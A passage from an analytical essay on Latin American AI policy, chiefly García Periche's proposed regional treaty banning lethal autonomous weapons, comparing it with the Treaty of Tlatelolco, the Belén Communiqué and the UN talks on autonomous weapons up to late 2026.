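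Openness reduces the region's bargaining power, since companies elsewhere can also use an open model without giving the region anything in return. The civil society text supports open models and calls for communities to control how their data is used. Those aims can conflict once anyone can download a model trained on a community's texts.

Latam-GPT's quality also matters. *ILIA 2025* presents it as a success story, but CENIA helps produce that index and is hardly a neutral judge. The model could handle the region's history and idioms well and still be worse than the best American models at most tasks, in which case Latin Americans would keep using the American ones. Even then, the project would have trained people and assembled data, and its builders would know from experience where existing standards fail, which is useful to a delegate in a standards meeting.

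The ENIA planned for the Dominican Republic to export AI services to its neighbours, but the country is taking part in regional integration as a customer. Central Noticias' *Tabuga y CENIA se unen para impulsar inteligencia artificial en RD*, on a Dominican government news site, reports that a local company, Tabuga, has become the official representative for CENIA's AI development services in the country.

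## The proposed regional treaty against autonomous weapons

García Periche's most specific proposal is a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons systems in Latin America. These weapons select targets and apply lethal force without human intervention. They include drones that recognise a person and fire without human approval, but not drones whose pilots pick the target over a video link. Activists say militaries have already used such weapons in a few conflicts but haven't yet deployed them widely, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

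### "IA por la Vida"

In the University of Oxford profile, García Periche claims to be leading the effort to develop the treaty, under the name "IA por la Vida" (AI for Life). Its principle is that "no machine should have the final decision about who lives or dies", and it aims to make Latin America "a pioneer in prioritizing life-enhancing AI over lethal automation".

García Periche has apparently published no draft text, list of supporters or timetable for the treaty, and no government seems to have taken up the proposal. The profile is undated, so García Periche may have dropped the idea since it was written.

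The principle also leaves open what counts as a human making the final decision. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each target a computer proposes still formally makes that decision. Diplomats and campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", partly to rule out this sort of rubber-stamping. García Periche's wording covers only decisions about people's lives, so it would presumably allow a system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles.

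Campaigners often make the moral case for the principle. *Expert panel social and humanitarian impact autonomous weapons* (2023), a Human Rights Watch presentation to a conference in Costa Rica, argues that machines cannot understand the value of a human life and so should not decide whether to end one.

President Abinader made a similar proposal at the ENIA launch in October 2023. According to En Segundos, he said his government would show responsible leadership in the region through an international treaty to ban the use of AI as a weapon of war. García Periche, who had worked on the strategy and spoke at the same event, may have suggested the idea. But En Segundos doesn't connect García Periche to the proposal, and Abinader could have got the idea elsewhere, because nearly every government in the region had called for a treaty on autonomous weapons eight months earlier.

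The two proposals also differ in scope. Abinader wanted an international treaty, and a ban on AI "as a weapon of war" could extend to software that only helps an officer choose targets. Few armies would accept such a broad ban. García Periche's treaty would be regional and cover only weapons that act alone.

### The precedent of Tlatelolco

García Periche doesn't explain how a region with so little AI of its own could be a pioneer in restricting military AI. The likely reasoning is that a country can refuse a weapon without being able to build it. This departs from García Periche's usual view that building technology comes first.

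Latin America has banned a type of weapon by regional treaty before. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed that another country's weapons could make the region a nuclear target. Its governments responded with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, opened for signature in Mexico City in February 1967. Members may not test, make, acquire or use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory. The treaty created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in an inhabited part of the world, a year before the global Non-Proliferation Treaty.

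All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Cuba was the last, in 2002. By 1979 the five recognised nuclear powers had ratified a protocol in which they promised, with some reservations, not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members. The South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia later set up their own nuclear-weapon-free zones.

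The Treaty of Tlatelolco did less to restrain Argentina and Brazil, the two countries in the region most able to build a bomb. Both had advanced nuclear programmes, and neither was fully bound by the treaty until 1994. By then they had civilian governments and had already agreed to inspect each other's facilities. The treaty gave them an existing agreement to join, but their improved relations with each other probably mattered more. It also did not lead any nuclear power to give up warheads.

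Some of the conditions that helped Tlatelolco still hold. Most of the region's governments would again be giving up a weapon they don't have. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, an article by two Human Rights Watch staff members, names ten countries that are investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons, none of them in Latin America. Tlatelolco's drafters also let willing states put the treaty into force among themselves without waiting for the rest. A new treaty could include the same provision, which would matter if Brazil or Argentina hesitated.

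Other conditions behind Tlatelolco don't apply to autonomous weapons. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and large plants that inspectors can visit, while autonomy is mostly software. The promise from the great powers would also be harder to get. They had little reason to threaten Latin America with nuclear weapons, so they gave up almost nothing by promising not to. An equivalent protocol would require the United States and Russia to promise not to use autonomous weapons against the region, and both have resisted binding rules on these weapons anywhere.

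### What it would add to the Belén Communiqué

The region had taken a common position before Abinader spoke. In February 2023, Costa Rica's government and FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, held the first regional meeting of governments on autonomous weapons. Representatives of 33 countries attended, according to The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023). They adopted the Belén Communiqué, which calls for the "urgent negotiation" of a legally binding international instrument with both prohibitions and regulations.

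Campaigners generally want the prohibitions to cover weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people. The regulations would keep humans in control of other systems with some autonomy. García Periche mentions only a ban. A treaty without the regulations would be simpler to negotiate, but it would not cover the many weapons that are only partly autonomous.

The communiqué was much stronger than two other texts from the same month. The United States proposed non-binding guidelines on the responsible military use of AI, and the Netherlands issued a "call to action" that it said 57 countries had endorsed. Mexico has since argued in a submission to the UN that, without clear international law, the word "responsible" must not imply acceptance of autonomous military capabilities.

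Moyes (2023), in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, conceded that the communiqué set no roadmap, but thought other regions could copy it. Caribbean states soon did, adopting a declaration through their regional organisation, CARICOM, and West African states did the same through theirs, ECOWAS. Both declarations called for a binding treaty, as ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) notes. Latin America has therefore already been a pioneer on this subject without García Periche's treaty.

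The proposed treaty is also the best example of the region acting together on AI. Governments that disagree about how to regulate companies agreed on a single issue, much as Cai and Guan would expect. Twelve Latin American and Caribbean states, including the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Venezuela, were among the 31 that first sponsored a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Argentina, Chile and Peru were not among them.

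The communiqué commits governments to seek a global treaty, but it doesn't stop them from buying autonomous weapons. A ratified regional treaty would legally prohibit such purchases, and it would bind later administrations unless they formally withdrew.

The regional treaty would probably do the most good if it covered police and border forces as well as armies. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons in armed conflict. Latin American governments rarely fight each other, but they do send armed forces against gangs and traffickers, so the first autonomous weapon in the region could easily belong to a police or border force.

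### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In the General Assembly, where states vote, large majorities have supported resolutions on the subject three years in a row.

| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained |
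|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Belarus, India, Mali and Russia opposed the 2023 UN resolution, and China, Israel, Iran and Türkiye were among the states that abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024). The 2024 resolution created a new forum for discussion, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). In October 2026, 163 states supported the next resolution at the committee stage, the figure in the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

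These majorities are weak evidence that governments want a treaty, because the resolutions require little. In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), states asked the CCW's parties to finish a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which a government can support without wanting a treaty.

The better measure is how many states say they are ready to negotiate. Since 2024 the Dutch chair of the CCW's expert group had been revising a "rolling text", a draft of what an instrument might contain. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month all 128 parties to the CCW agreed on a text defining the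 weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

A CCW review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate. Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in proposing to start negotiations, but after overnight talks the parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that Russia had insisted on dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The instrument's legal status is still undecided.

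Deen reports that the strongest resistance came from the United States and Russia. The United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI in November 2025, after supporting a similar one in 2024. Its delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

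The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the Geneva outcome a "significant achievement", while admitting that others might view it less favorably. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The ICRC's view seems closer to the truth, since after a week of meetings the parties agreed only to continue talks, and any one of them can still block the result in 2028.

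### Whether a regional ban would do any good

An obvious objection to the treaty is that it would bind almost none of the countries that matter, because its members don't build these weapons. It would not have stopped any of the drones used in Ukraine. The usual answer is that widely accepted bans put pressure even on countries that refuse to join, and campaigners cite the 1997 treaty against landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, but most of the world gave up landmines anyway. This answer is weaker now that Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left that treaty out of fear of Russia. Governments may keep to a ban only while they feel safe without the weapon. Latin American governments face less danger from their neighbours, so a ban there might last longer.

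A more convincing reply is that countries can acquire these weapons without building them. The ICRC (2026) warns in a Spanish-language advocacy paper that autonomous weapons can spread to armed groups and criminal organisations. That is a practical danger in countries where cartels are already well armed. A treaty can't bind a cartel, but the countries that join it could agree to make possession a crime, control the sale of key components and share information about seizures. García Periche's two sentences include none of these measures, which would be the most useful part of the treaty for many of the region's people.

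Verification is a harder problem. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second, so inspectors couldn't count these weapons as they would count warheads. Some arms treaties manage without strict inspection. The landmine treaty, for example, relies largely on governments' own reports. But the treaty against biological weapons has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it.

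Latin American governments have one advantage here, because they buy much of their advanced equipment from abroad. They could require suppliers to disable autonomous targeting, keep records of who approved each strike, and open purchase contracts to a regional body. A determined government could still cheat, but these checks would make it harder for an army to acquire such weapons by accident or through a quiet upgrade.

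Finally, a regional treaty could hinder a global one. The region's foreign ministries have few specialists, and the same people would have to work on both texts in 2027 and 2028. Opponents of a global treaty could also point to the regional one as proof that each region can settle the matter for itself. If Latin America adopted its own definition of an autonomous weapon, it might reopen a question that 128 countries have only just agreed on.

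Tlatelolco suggests these risks are manageable. It came before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose drafters then included the right of regions to make such agreements. A regional treaty would also avoid the veto that has held up the CCW, and it would include the Caribbean states that, as Moyes notes, are outside that convention. Rauf says the states keenest on binding rules are increasingly prepared to pursue them elsewhere if the CCW remains blocked. The Just Security article, written by campaigners for this approach, correctly notes that like-minded governments have negotiated other weapons bans in 15 months or less once they stopped requiring consensus.

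Latin American governments would lose little by drafting a treaty now, using the definition from September 2026 and letting countries outside the region join. If the CCW produces a treaty in 2028, they can merge their work into it. Otherwise, they would have a draft ready for a wider group of states, which "IA por la Vida" has not produced so far.
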